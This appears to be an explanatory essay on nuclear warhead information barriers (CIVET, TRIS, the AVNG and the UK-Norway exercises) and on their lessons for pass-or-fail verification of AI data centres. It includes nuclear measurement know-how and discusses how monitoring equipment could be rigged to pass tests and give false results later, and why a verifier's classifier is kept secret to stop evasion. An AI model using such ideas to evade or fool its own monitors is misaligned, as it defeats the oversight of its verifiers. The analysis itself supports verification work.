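# Nuclear information barriers as a model for pass-or-fail AI monitoring

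## What an information barrier does and whom it must keep out

An information barrier is a set of hardware, software and procedures that measures something secret, tests the measurement against an agreed criterion and releases only the result of that test. American laboratories began work on such equipment in the late 1980s, Russian ones joined in during the 1990s, and Britain and Norway started on a simpler design together in 2007. The aim was to let one country check that another was dismantling its nuclear warheads, without learning how to build one. Researchers who study possible agreements on AI have since faced a similar problem. A foreign state might want to check what a data centre is computing, but the owner will not let it read the models, code and private messages inside.

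### The warhead in the sealed container

Nuclear arms treaties have mostly dealt with warheads indirectly, by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and easy to count, and by setting rules about how many warheads each vehicle carries. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, expect the next stage of arms control to count warheads directly and perhaps limit them. An inspector under such a treaty would have to decide whether a sealed container holds the declared warhead or a dummy with some radioactive material inside. Opening the container would make this technically straightforward, but no state with nuclear weapons is likely to allow it.

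States keep warhead designs from foreign inspectors partly for national security, since these designs are among their most closely guarded secrets, and partly for legal reasons. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the recognised nuclear-weapon states to help any other state make nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids the other members to seek or receive such help. If a Norwegian inspector examined a British warhead freely, both governments would be in breach. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper by the two countries for a review conference of the treaty, describes the lengths they went to to avoid this even in research. In their joint exercises they swapped roles, so that Norway played the nuclear power, and used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of the bomb's core.

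Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons that pass through the closed container. The inspector needs that radiation as evidence, but the layers around the nuclear material absorb and scatter some of it. Mayhew and colleagues point out that the resulting distortions can reveal the warhead's interior structure. The raw measurement is therefore secret too, and something has to stand between the detector and the inspector.

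In the British-Norwegian prototype, a germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays that reach it. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the pattern identifies the material. An electronic unit then runs an agreed program to check whether the energies match the declared material. If they do, a green light comes on. A red light means the material is absent or there is too little of it. The unit immediately deletes the data and gives the inspector no other information.

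A green light shows that the container holds the declared type of radioactive material, but not that it holds a warhead. Norway and the United Kingdom therefore treat the device as one tool among several, alongside the seals, cameras and radiation sweeps that inspectors use to follow a container from room to room. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) lists three things that verification as a whole must achieve: sensitivity (catching deliberate hoaxes), specificity (confirming genuine warheads) and privacy. The barrier itself provides only privacy, so a poor test behind it will still give a worthless answer.

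### The vocabulary

The processor compares the measurement with either an attribute or a template. An attribute is a property with an agreed threshold that an item must meet to pass, such as "more than 2 kg of plutonium", an example Yan and Glaser give in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An inspector who sees a pass on that test cannot tell whether the container holds three kilograms or five. If the attribute is a range of values, a narrow range reveals the approximate true value, while a wide one makes it easier to pass off other radioactive material as a warhead.

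A template is a stored measurement of a trusted item, against which later items are compared. The parties might, for instance, pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, record its radiation "fingerprint", and test every other warhead of that type against the recording. The parties then don't have to agree on numbers. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. But the recording is itself a secret that somebody must store between inspections, and a fake chosen as the reference would invalidate every comparison made with it.

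Both methods depend on a machine that each side has reason to suspect. Authentication is the inspecting side's assurance that the equipment reports true results: an inspector who puts a known, unclassified source in front of the detector and sees the correct light has done a little of it. Certification is the inspected side's assurance that the equipment is safe to use and leaks no secrets, as when the host's engineers search it for a hidden transmitter before it goes anywhere near a warhead. (Yan and Glaser, like many specialists, also use "authentication" for the check on the warhead. "Warhead confirmation" is a clearer name for that.)

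The last two terms come from cryptography. A commitment is a short fingerprint, or hash, computed from a record, which fixes the record's contents without revealing them. An operator could hand over the hash of today's activity log and keep the log. If it later had to produce the log, anyone could recompute the hash and see whether even one character had changed. Where an outsider might guess the contents and test the guess, the operator first mixes in a secret random number. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a warhead version from Princeton, the host preloads the detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead should produce, so a genuine warhead cancels it and the inspector sees a blank. Yan and Glaser explain that this is attractive because the sensitive data never exist in readable form, so no electronics are needed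 to hide them.

### Who holds the secrets

In a warhead inspection, the government that owns the secret also controls the site, and the procedures take advantage of this. In Britain and Norway's June 2009 exercise, the host supplied the instruments used in the secure area, its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched, and it read the inspectors' notes before they left. The host also decided when to release the measurement data for analysis. This control doesn't put the secret at risk because the host already knows what is in its own warhead, so the barrier only has to keep information from the inspectors.

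The secrets at an AI data centre belong to its operator and its users. The operator, the company or agency that runs the site, holds model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and training methods that rivals would pay a great deal for. Users send in documents, questions and business records. The host government, the state on whose territory the site stands, may have no more right to read these secrets than the verifier, the foreign state or international body that checks compliance.

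If the parties copied the nuclear procedure without changes, host government officials would supply the instruments, take the measurements and keep the data until release. The verifier would learn only whether the result was a pass or a fail, but the host government would have whatever the instruments had recorded about a company and its customers. A barrier for AI may therefore have to keep this information from the host government as well as the verifier.

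The barrier does not always need this second face. If the operator is a government agency working on government data, the situation is close to the nuclear one. Most governments can also already compel companies on their soil to hand over a good deal of information, and a barrier cannot take such powers away. The realistic aim is to keep monitoring from adding to them.

The verifier may also have information to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a classifier that would screen the inputs and outputs of AI models for violations, but that one of the countries concerned could not inspect, presumably because anyone who could study the classifier could practise getting past it.

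| Who holds it | What they hold | Who might want it | Who must not get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state, in a warhead inspection | Warhead design and composition | The inspecting state, or anyone seeking a bomb | The inspector |
| Operator of a data centre | Model weights, code, training methods | Rival companies, foreign states, the host government | The verifier and the host government |
| Users | Queries, documents, personal data | The host government, foreign intelligence services, competitors | The verifier and the host government |
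| Host government | Its own military or intelligence computing | Foreign states | The verifier |
| Verifier | The details of any test that a cheat could learn to evade | An operator or government planning a violation | The operator and the host government |

Everyone in the table may see the verdict, so it should contain little information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that compliance tests could output as little as a yes or no. That is one bit, while a large model's weights or a full training dataset may run to terabytes, so a useful answer can be far smaller than the data a thief would need. The paper also accepts that a yes or no may leave matters unclear, and that clearing them up would mean giving up some secrecy.

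### Baker's comparison with AI

The fullest comparison between the two fields is *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Mauricio Baker, of Stanford University, did most of the work as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. The paper covers only rules on training large models with thousands of specialised chips, and only checks that rely on mechanisms built into those chips, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity. Baker's conclusion was "qualified optimism". He thought that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those nuclear arms control had already handled.

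He had some grounds for this. In each of the three families of nuclear agreement he reviewed (non-proliferation, American-Russian arms limits, and test bans), the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had missed secret facilities. He also thought the nuclear and AI cases were similar in several ways. Uranium and AI chips both have lawful and unlawful uses and are kept at sites full of sensitive information, and the rules in both fields would bind companies as well as governments. States had also allowed inspectors close to secrets. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover, a very simple information barrier that hid the warheads' shape.

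Accounting was what carried over best. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do not examine every item in a nuclear plant; they take random samples large enough to make cheating a bad bet. Baker applied the same reasoning to chips. If a serious violation needs M chips out of a world total of N, and the inspectors want to catch it with probability p, they must examine about

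log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

chips in each round. He assumed a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion chips, a violation that ties up between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year, and a 90% chance of detection. The answer is between roughly 580,000 and 58,000 chips a year. He put the IAEA's own workload at around 140,000 items a year in physical inventories, plus some 25,000 seals, so the burden would be of a familiar order. These are rough figures, as he says himself.

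But sampling of this kind establishes only that the chips are where their owners say and that nobody has tampered with them. It does not show what the chips have computed, and there the nuclear analogy is much weaker. Enriching uranium to weapons grade releases particles that inspectors can detect, and Baker saw no obvious equivalent for AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) likewise argues that a visitor to a data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a forbidden one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic problem, the lack of any agreed measurement. Nuclear checks rest on physical quantities that trained experts can validate independently, but no method yet detects harmful outcomes from AI systems in advance in a way that all experts would accept. That objection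 applies most strongly to rules about what a model might do, and less to rules about how much computing a training run used, which is more like a weight or a length.

Baker also wrote that nuclear arms control "offers no obvious analogues" to verification centred on software or hardware. This seems too pessimistic, and the likely reason is that he reviewed the methods treaties had put into practice. According to Mayhew and colleagues, no treaty has ever used one of the systems for confirming warheads, so his comparison largely left out the research on information barriers. That research is the nuclear field's closest analogue. Its central problem was how two governments that distrust each other could both satisfy themselves that a small computer was running the right program and no other.

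He also did not treat the host government as a party to be kept out. He expected objections from chip users afraid of "spies and saboteurs", and he thought that inspectors could respect privacy by visiting data centres rather than households and by using methods that preserve secrecy. Avoiding households protects privacy less than it seems to, since a household's correspondence with an AI system is in the data centre. The nuclear precedent does not help much either. To verify civil nuclear material, states require companies to keep accounts and report them to the government, which passes the reports on to the IAEA. That arrangement is sensible for kilograms of uranium, but it would send computing records through the host government.

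### The political position in late 2026

New START expired in February 2026. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues see no successor in sight, and note that the two largest nuclear arsenals are without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades. They reviewed 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight provisions. Agreements with independent verification clustered in the 1990s, when there were seventeen, and there were none in the 2000s. They explain that such agreements need mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel very vulnerable, and they think that moment has passed.

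Information barriers let governments that have little trust in each other carry out inspections, but developing the barriers takes years of cooperation. Norway and the United Kingdom considered joint design essential, because a coloured light convinces only people who helped build the device that controls it. They had been working together for about three years when they reported on their first prototypes. Some of this preparatory work can go on without a treaty. In 2024, the United Nations General Assembly began setting up a group of scientific and technical experts on nuclear disarmament verification, which Mayhew and colleagues expect to start work in 2027.

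## How the warhead systems turned a measurement into pass or fail

The barrier prototypes that laboratories have built since the late 1980s differ in what they measure and how they reduce it to a pass or fail. MacArthur, who worked on several of these systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that only the data inside such a machine are secret, so its design can be public and both countries can study it. MacArthur adds that the best way to protect data is never to collect them, advice that the designers followed to very different degrees.

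### Matching a stored fingerprint

*CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988) introduced one of the earliest designs, from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. According to *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001), the laboratory first wanted to limit what inspectors could see in detailed radiographs of a sealed container. The US Department of Energy thought a gamma-ray instrument would suit more kinds of agreement, so the project switched to one early on.

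CIVET used a germanium detector, which can separate gamma rays of nearly equal energy, and a custom single-board computer with no operating system. All of the computer's memory was on four removable cards. The first held the program. The inspecting side supplied the second, which held check data for every word of the program, and the processor halted if a word did not match. The host kept the third, which held the template, but the data for unscrambling it were on the inspecting side's card, so neither side could use the template alone. The fourth was working memory, which lost its contents when the power went off. An operator chose from a short menu on a keypad, and the inspector saw only "go" or "no-go".

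In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) class CIVET as an attribute system, although Vanier and colleagues describe a menu option for comparing templates. The hardware could probably have supported either method, since the program also included routines for analysing individual gamma-ray peaks. Teams used CIVET on warheads and warhead components in exercises for the US Departments of Energy and Defense, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*. Russian specialists later studied the design on paper, looking for places where either side might hide a transmitter or a memory chip.

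Sandia National Laboratories chose a much coarser measurement. Since 1994, staff at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles warheads, had used a portable Sandia instrument to confirm which plutonium cores, or "pits", were in which sealed containers. They needed no barrier because they were allowed to know the answer. In 1997 Sandia tested, at Los Alamos and Pantex, a version meant for foreign inspectors. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, report that it matched templates reliably without revealing classified information, but it ran on a laptop, which is hard to inspect, and its only barrier was that the screen showed nothing secret.

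Sandia developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, to address these faults. It had two identical processors in a welded steel case, with a steel plate between them. One processor handled the secret data and the other handled the keypad and small screen. Once secret data were in the machine, the processors could exchange only whole numbers, each standing for a fixed message or command.

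TRIS works through the following steps:

1. It measures the background radiation, then calibrates itself against two gamma rays of known energy from a little thorium inside the detector housing.
2. It measures the container and sorts the detected gamma rays into just 17 broad energy groups.
3. It subtracts the background and works out the statistical uncertainty in each group.
4. If the item is the trusted reference, it stores the 17 results as the template. If it is a later item, it compares the results with the template.

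The comparison uses a standard statistic, the reduced chi-square:

χ² = (1/ν) × Σ (mᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here mᵢ is the count in group i for the container under test, tᵢ is the template's count for the same group, σᵢ is the combined uncertainty and ν is the number of independent comparisons, about 17. Suppose the template has 10,000 counts in one group, the new container has 10,300 and the uncertainty is 150. That group contributes (300/150)², or 4. TRIS confirms the item if the average over all the groups is below 4, so it tolerates a typical mismatch of about two standard deviations. The real tolerance is wider because Sandia's engineers deliberately enlarged the uncertainties, since two genuine warheads of one type can differ slightly in the isotopes they contain.

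Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, count 16 groups instead of 17 and find it remarkable that so few numbers are enough. Such a short record would reveal less if stolen than a detailed spectrum would, but it is still secret. It is also quick to collect. Kütt and Glaser say template measurements take a few minutes, while attribute measurements take several hours.

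Templates must be stored between inspections, so TRIS protects them with a digital signature. Each side supplies a secret random number, and the machine uses both to derive a signing key that neither side can work out alone. The key disappears when the machine loses power, but the signature stays with the template on a small memory chip. At the next inspection, the machine rejects any template with an invalid signature, so whoever kept the chip cannot substitute a template made from a dummy. Sandia finished a second version of TRIS in 2011, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third with the same division between secret and open processors.

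### Six tests and an imaginary container

American laboratories also built two prototypes that tested attributes instead of templates. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) dates their showings to June 1999 and the following summer. The second, the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, was more ambitious. Its designers wanted to measure a real nuclear weapon component in front of a Russian delegation without revealing anything classified, and to persuade the Russians that an inspecting country could confirm that such a machine's results were genuine.

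The system had three detectors. Two recorded gamma rays and were called Pu300/600 and Pu900, apparently after the energies they examined in thousands of electronvolts (keV). The third was a neutron multiplicity counter, which records whether neutrons arrive singly or in bursts. Fission releases several neutrons at once, while some other reactions release them one at a time.

Suppose the host puts a sealed container in front of these detectors in the summer of 2000. It holds 3 kg of plutonium metal last purified in 1985. The thresholds below come from the demonstration, but the readings are invented.

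| Test | Condition for a pass | Reading | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma-ray peaks at least five standard deviations above background | More than 13 | Green |
| Isotopic ratio | Less than 0.1 of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | 0.06 | Green |
| Mass | More than 500 g | 3.0 kg | Green |
| Age | Last purified before 1 January 1997 | 1985 | Green |
| No oxide | Neutron ratio "alpha" not above 0.5, or no 871-keV peak | Alpha 0.1, no peak | Green |
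| Symmetry | No detector bank more than 15% from the average of all eight | 8% | Green |

For the first test, the computer looks for several of plutonium's known gamma-ray energies. The detector counts 12,000 gamma rays at one of these energies, and a background measurement of the same length gives 10,000. The uncertainty in the difference is the square root of 22,000, or about 148, so the excess of 2,000 is far too large to be chance. The isotopic ratio then separates weapons material from most reactor fuel, because plutonium for weapons spends only a short time in a reactor, so little of it turns into plutonium-240.

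Measuring the mass requires both kinds of detector. Plutonium-240 emits most of the fission neutrons, so the neutron counter effectively measures the mass of that isotope, which here is 170 g. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.06, so there must be 170/0.06, or about 2,830 g, of plutonium-239, which makes 3.0 kg in all. The threshold of 500 g was a shrewd choice because the United States had already declared that every plutonium pit in its weapons contained at least that much, so the Russians could not learn anything new about a particular design from a pass.

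The age test depends on plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium about every 14 years. Purification removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. By mid-2000, just over half of the plutonium-241 in the imaginary container has decayed, compared with about 16% in material from the cut-off date.

Plutonium oxide is a powder or ceramic that fuel plants handle in large quantities, whereas weapons use metal. In oxide, alpha particles from the plutonium strike oxygen nuclei and knock out single neutrons. The ratio of these neutrons to those from spontaneous fission, called alpha, is close to zero in clean metal. Oxide also tends to emit a gamma ray at 871 keV. The computer reports oxide only if alpha is above 0.5 and the 871-keV peak stands at least three standard deviations above background. If either sign is missing,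 the container passes. Requiring both signs protects an honest host from a false alarm, but a container of oxide would pass if shielding hid its gamma-ray peak.

The last test checks for the rounded, even shape expected of a weapon component. The neutron counter has eight banks of detectors around the container, and they read 1,000, 1,040, 1,080, 1,020, 980, 930, 960 and 990 counts per second. The average is 1,000, and every bank is within 8% of it. If the third bank had read 1,300 instead, the average would have risen to about 1,028 and that bank would have been 26% above it, which would have given a red light.

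Six green lights show the inspector that the container held more than half a kilogram of old plutonium metal, low in plutonium-240 and arranged fairly evenly.

The Americans began the demonstration by measuring two unclassified objects with the data visible. One was an uneven stack of plutonium plates with a high share of plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kg of plutonium oxide. Each should fail at least one test, so measuring them could show that the machine was able to produce a red light. The Americans then switched to secure mode and measured the weapon component. Afterwards, the Russian delegation chose the oxide for a second measurement, in secure mode, to see whether the results stayed the same. Finally, the Americans showed that any attempt to breach the barrier shut the system down.

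Secrecy made the prototypes hard to repair. Langner and colleagues recall that intermittent faults appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where engineers could have seen what was wrong, and that the builders lost a good deal of time looking for the causes. They considered displaying error codes that only the host could read. This is reasonable when the host already owns the secret, but error codes that only the host government could read would need much closer examination at a commercial data centre.

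### The Trilateral Initiative and its Russian prototype

Many of the specialists at the American demonstration were also working on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to put such machines into regular use. Russia proposed it, and it began in 1996 as a study by Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both countries had more plutonium and enriched uranium than their shrinking arsenals needed, and they wanted the agency to confirm that the surplus never went back into weapons. Some of the surplus was still weapon components, whose shape and composition the agency's inspectors were not allowed to learn.

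Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* reports that the parties agreed to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether the amount exceeded a threshold set for the site. When the study ended, they had worked out a method only for plutonium. The machine meant to make these checks is known as the AVNG, for "attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays". It combined a germanium detector with a neutron multiplicity counter, as in the American demonstration, but without the tests for age, oxide and symmetry.

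The specification that Langner and colleagues describe followed MacArthur's advice to collect little data. The mass calculation needs both neutron and gamma-ray readings, so the AVNG was to take them at the same time rather than store one secret set while waiting for the other. It had no hard drives. The program was on chips that nobody could rewrite, and all secret data were in memory that emptied when it lost power. A few simple switches were the only controls. An inspector could see everything in open mode, but only a yes or no in secure mode. A separate "watchdog" circuit cut the power if anyone opened the equipment in secure mode. Apart from the power supply, this circuit had no connection to the measuring computers, so they could not detect which mode they were in and operate differently when an inspector could check.

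In 2001 the parties still had not agreed on the mass threshold, which they expected to depend on the stock being inspected. VNIIEF, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, eventually built a machine there with a threshold of 2 kg. *Testing the AVNG*, a joint paper by VNIIEF and Los Alamos, lists the machine's other two attributes as the presence of plutonium and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The imaginary container would have passed all three tests. A similar one with 1.2 kg of metal would have passed all six American tests but failed the Russian mass test, so the same object could pass or fail depending on the agreement under which it was inspected.

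The builders tested the AVNG with plutonium samples above and below the thresholds, so they could check red lights as well as green. In June 2009 they showed it to a joint Russian and American audience in Sarov. *AVNG system demonstration* describes them running it in both modes with several sources of more than a kilogram each. According to Mayhew, the Russian security officials were satisfied.

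By then the programme it was meant to serve had ended. American and Russian leaders had declared the study complete in 2002, and the three parties never met in that format again. Mayhew thinks the main cause was a loss of political will before the technical and legal work was ready. The parties also had unresolved disputes, including over how each side could trust the equipment and when monitoring of a batch of plutonium could end. Money seems to have been a lesser problem, since one unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year. The wider politics of 2002 were also unfavourable. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo point out in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that the arms treaty Moscow and Washington signed that year contained no verification provisions. The two countries' scientists finished the AVNG on their own, but the agency would still have had to examine it before relying on it.

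### Torland, Luvania and the Odin bomb

Britain and Norway could have breached the Non-Proliferation Treaty just by discussing how to measure a warhead's plutonium. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* explains that the two teams therefore designed their first barrier for cobalt-60, so that they could discuss every technical problem freely. Cobalt-60 was also easy to detect because it emits two strong, well-separated gamma rays. Detecting them is little evidence that the same barrier could handle plutonium, whose spectrum is far more crowded.

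The cobalt source went into a mock weapon for an exercise that NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) describes most fully. Norway played the Kingdom of Torland, a nuclear power with ten remaining "Odin" gravity bombs, and Britain played the Republic of Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Torland invited the Luvanians to watch it dismantle one of the ten bombs. They came in December 2008 to look over the site and negotiate access, and returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement.

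Over several days, Torland's staff took the bomb apart out of the inspectors' sight and, at agreed points, presented the radioactive part in a new sealed container. The inspectors relied on the barrier four times, and it gave a pass each time. Every other container leaving the area went past an ordinary radiation detector with no barrier, because a container that is supposed to be empty has no secret to protect. Together, the two checks were meant to show that the radioactive part was still where Torland said it was and that nobody had carried any of it out by another route.

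The Luvanians wrote that they were highly confident that the declared objects had moved through the declared process. They were less sure what the objects were. The bomb was not actually an Odin, and nothing they saw or measured could prove that it was, although Torland had shown them its casing and some censored papers with serial numbers and dates.

For the next exercise, in December 2010, the organisers made the host less helpful. Britain now played Torland, at its own Atomic Weapons Establishment, with instructions to put security first and volunteer nothing. The Norwegian inspectors got no building plans, and safety rules limited them to four people and 75 minutes per visit. The two sides also understood "facility" differently. The inspectors thought their time covered only the room with the container, but the hosts included the area where everyone had to change into protective clothing,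 which used up much of the visit. Torland also refused to say how the container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether a radiation detector would work through its walls or how the host might fool one. They left with little confidence, including in the information barrier, which had not yet been switched on.

The partners moved on to real plutonium soon afterwards. Norway and the United Kingdom reported to the 2015 treaty review conference that their barrier could check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed value. This is the AVNG's isotopic test with the ratio inverted. The computer has to separate several gamma-ray lines that are very close in energy. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, place plutonium-240's useful line at 642.4 keV, with plutonium-239 lines at 640.0 and 645.9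 keV and an americium line at 641.5 keV. The closeness also helps, because any material between the plutonium and the detector weakens all of these lines almost equally and so barely changes their proportions.

The team tested the barrier in the autumn of 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams and with European inspectors present. The team then improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples. Göttsche and Kirchner call the British-Norwegian method's results "rather satisfactory", with some bias. All the tests used known samples under laboratory conditions. The two governments described the device as a research tool that would be hard to use in a working weapons plant.

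### What a pass does not prove

None of the attributes is unique to warheads. The imaginary container passed six tests, but a plain ball of old weapons-grade plutonium would have passed them too. A state could therefore keep a warhead and give up some spare plutonium in its place without failing any of the tests.

Stricter thresholds would make cheating harder, but they would also reveal more, and shielding limits how strict they can be. Göttsche and Kirchner suspect that the 500 g threshold may have been set low partly to allow for undeclared shielding, which makes the measured mass smaller than the true mass. Shielding also affects the other tests. A third of a millimetre of lead absorbs half the gamma rays at 150 keV, while at 600 keV it takes more than five millimetres, which is one reason designers prefer the lines near 640 keV.

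Plutonium also absorbs its own gamma rays. At 600 keV, 2.4 mm of the metal absorbs half of them, and ten such layers let through only about one in a thousand, so the isotopic test examines little more than the surface. A cheat could in principle cover lower-grade plutonium with a layer of weapons-grade metal. By the simplified arithmetic used earlier, this would also inflate the mass reading. A kilogram of plutonium with a ratio of 0.4 contains about 286 g of plutonium-240. If the computer divides that by the 0.06 measured at the surface, it will report about 5 kg. Göttsche and Kirchner therefore treat the gamma-ray method as robust only where the isotopes are evenly mixed.

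Uranium is even harder to measure, because a little shielding can block too many of its gamma rays and it emits few neutrons of its own. The equipment may have to bombard the object with neutrons. The Trilateral Initiative, the American demonstration and the British-Norwegian barrier all tested only for plutonium. An American proposal for a later system added attributes for uranium and for high explosive, but Kütt and Glaser report that nobody built a prototype.

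A template avoids most of these problems, since a lump of metal is unlikely to match a real warhead's fingerprint across all 17 energy groups. But the inspectors need some independent reason to believe that the reference item used to make the template is genuine, which specialists call the initialisation problem. Taking the reference warhead straight from a deployed missile helps, because a state that relies on its missiles for defence would run a serious risk by arming them with dummies. The parties could also put the reference item through attribute tests first, or trace its history in the host's records, as the Luvanians tried to do. NORSAR considers such records of limited value unless something links them to the measurements.

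The order of difficulty may be different for a data centre. A plutonium threshold is based on decades of physics. A fingerprint of "permitted computing" would need a reference that both sides accepted as permitted, and software changes far more often than warheads do.

### What treaties have used instead

No treaty has used any of these barriers, and in 2019 Kütt and Glaser found that thirty years of work had produced no viable system. By "viable" they meant that the host would let the system measure classified items and the inspector would have high confidence in the answer, perhaps after examining the equipment once the measurement was over. Prototypes had met one condition or the other, but never both. The measurement methods have a better record than the barriers. Pantex began matching pits with templates in 1994, and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee has checked weapon components in a comparable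 way since 1996, but in both cases the United States was checking its own property.

Rival states have used radiation measurements to verify treaties when the readings were fairly harmless to share. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked much like it. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, without much disruption to the missile base. The inspectors could read the neutron count directly, and it reveals much less about a warhead's construction than a detailed gamma-ray spectrum.

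It also made the equipment easier to trust. Seager and colleagues note that under the INF Treaty and START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, the inspecting side supplied the radiation detectors. TRIS would hold classified data, so the host had to provide it instead. The more a measurement can reveal, the less control the inspector is likely to have over the instrument. Anyone designing checks for AI data centres therefore has good reason to look first for quantities that can be shown openly, and to use the barrier only for questions those quantities cannot settle.

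New START used neutron detectors for an even simpler check. If the host declared an object on a missile or at a base non-nuclear, inspectors could check that it emitted no more neutrons than its surroundings. An honest declaration meant there was no warhead, so there was no design to hide. But of the two main bomb materials, only plutonium emits many neutrons, so the detector could have missed a weapon that contained only uranium.

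## How two distrustful sides check the same equipment

Two countries can agree that the plans for an information barrier are correct and still distrust the machine itself. The inspector fears that the machine shows a green light whatever is in the container, while the host fears that it stores or transmits the measurement.

Either fear would be fairly easy to settle on its own, but settling both is difficult because whoever handles the machine last can alter it. If the inspector's engineers handle it last, the host cannot be sure that they left nothing inside, and if the host's engineers do, the inspector cannot be sure that they did not rewire the light. In practice the host usually has the advantage. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, note that the equipment will most likely stay with the host before an inspection,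 which gives the host opportunities to tamper with it. At a data centre, the operator, the host government and the verifier might all want to be the last to handle the equipment.

### From joint design to the sealed case

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a procedure from Los Alamos that gives neither side the last look:

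1. The two sides develop the system together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection, and one or more others to take away.
4. The inspector's engineers examine the copies they took, and can destroy them in the process.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for the inspection.
6. They use it.

The host relies on the first two steps, since it has already approved every copy the inspector could choose. The inspector relies on the joint development, the random choice, the examination and the test.

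Joint design exposes features that one side might have hidden in the plans, and it makes the two sides agree early on what the machine should do. But it only covers the plans, and a factory can build something slightly different. An engineer may also approve a circuit without seeing how an opponent could misuse it.

A simple design leaves fewer places to hide anything and makes an examination shorter and more thorough. In an account of its first fifteen years of joint research with Britain, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) calls simplicity essential because complicated systems could cause trouble over a long period of monitoring. Brookhaven's CIVET followed this principle. A simple machine can still contain a bad part, but the two sides can reduce that risk by buying ordinary components anonymously, so that the manufacturer does not know which ones will end up in a barrier.

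Random selection works against a host that alters some of the copies. Suppose there are n copies, of which the host has rigged t. The inspector uses one and takes k others apart, and the examination always recognises a rigged copy. The host succeeds only if the copy in use is rigged and all the examined ones are clean, which has a probability of

(t/n) × C(n − t, k) / C(n − 1, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten copies and four examinations, rigging one copy works 10% of the time, rigging two works 11% and rigging three works 8%. The host's best chance is therefore one in nine. If all ten copies contain a flaw that the examination cannot see, however, the chance is 100%, and building more copies makes no difference. The inspector also has to know that the copy in the inspection room is the one he chose.

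A test on a known source catches broken equipment and crude fakes, such as a green light wired straight to the power supply. The inspector needs to see failures as well as passes, and should choose the details of the test late. Even then, a rigged machine might work correctly during the test and give a false pass later. For instance, it could work properly unless it detects a faint gamma ray from an unusual isotope, which the host would hide in a container's lid only when it wanted a false pass. For a related reason, the AVNG's designers prevented its computers from detecting whether they were in open or secure mode.

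Equipment that no one has tampered with can also pass a test and then measure something else poorly. American and British teams found this in a large dismantlement exercise in 2011, when they used the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System, a Sandia machine that estimates the minimum mass of plutonium. According to NNSA, the estimate depended crucially on assumptions about the object. If those assumptions were wrong, every part of the machine could be authentic and the estimate could still mislead the inspector.

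Seals and custody protect the equipment between uses. The two countries worked on cases threaded with optical fibres and on tags with features that are very hard to copy. A good seal shows that somebody has opened the case, but it cannot prevent the opening or reveal a change made before the case was sealed. If a seal is broken, the inspector also has to decide whether to doubt the previous measurements.

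None of these procedures covers the whole path from the container to the pass-or-fail light. Even a detector that no one has tampered with is useless if the host has pointed it at the wrong container. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) argues that certification and authentication should apply to the whole system, not just its hardware.

### What joint work has achieved

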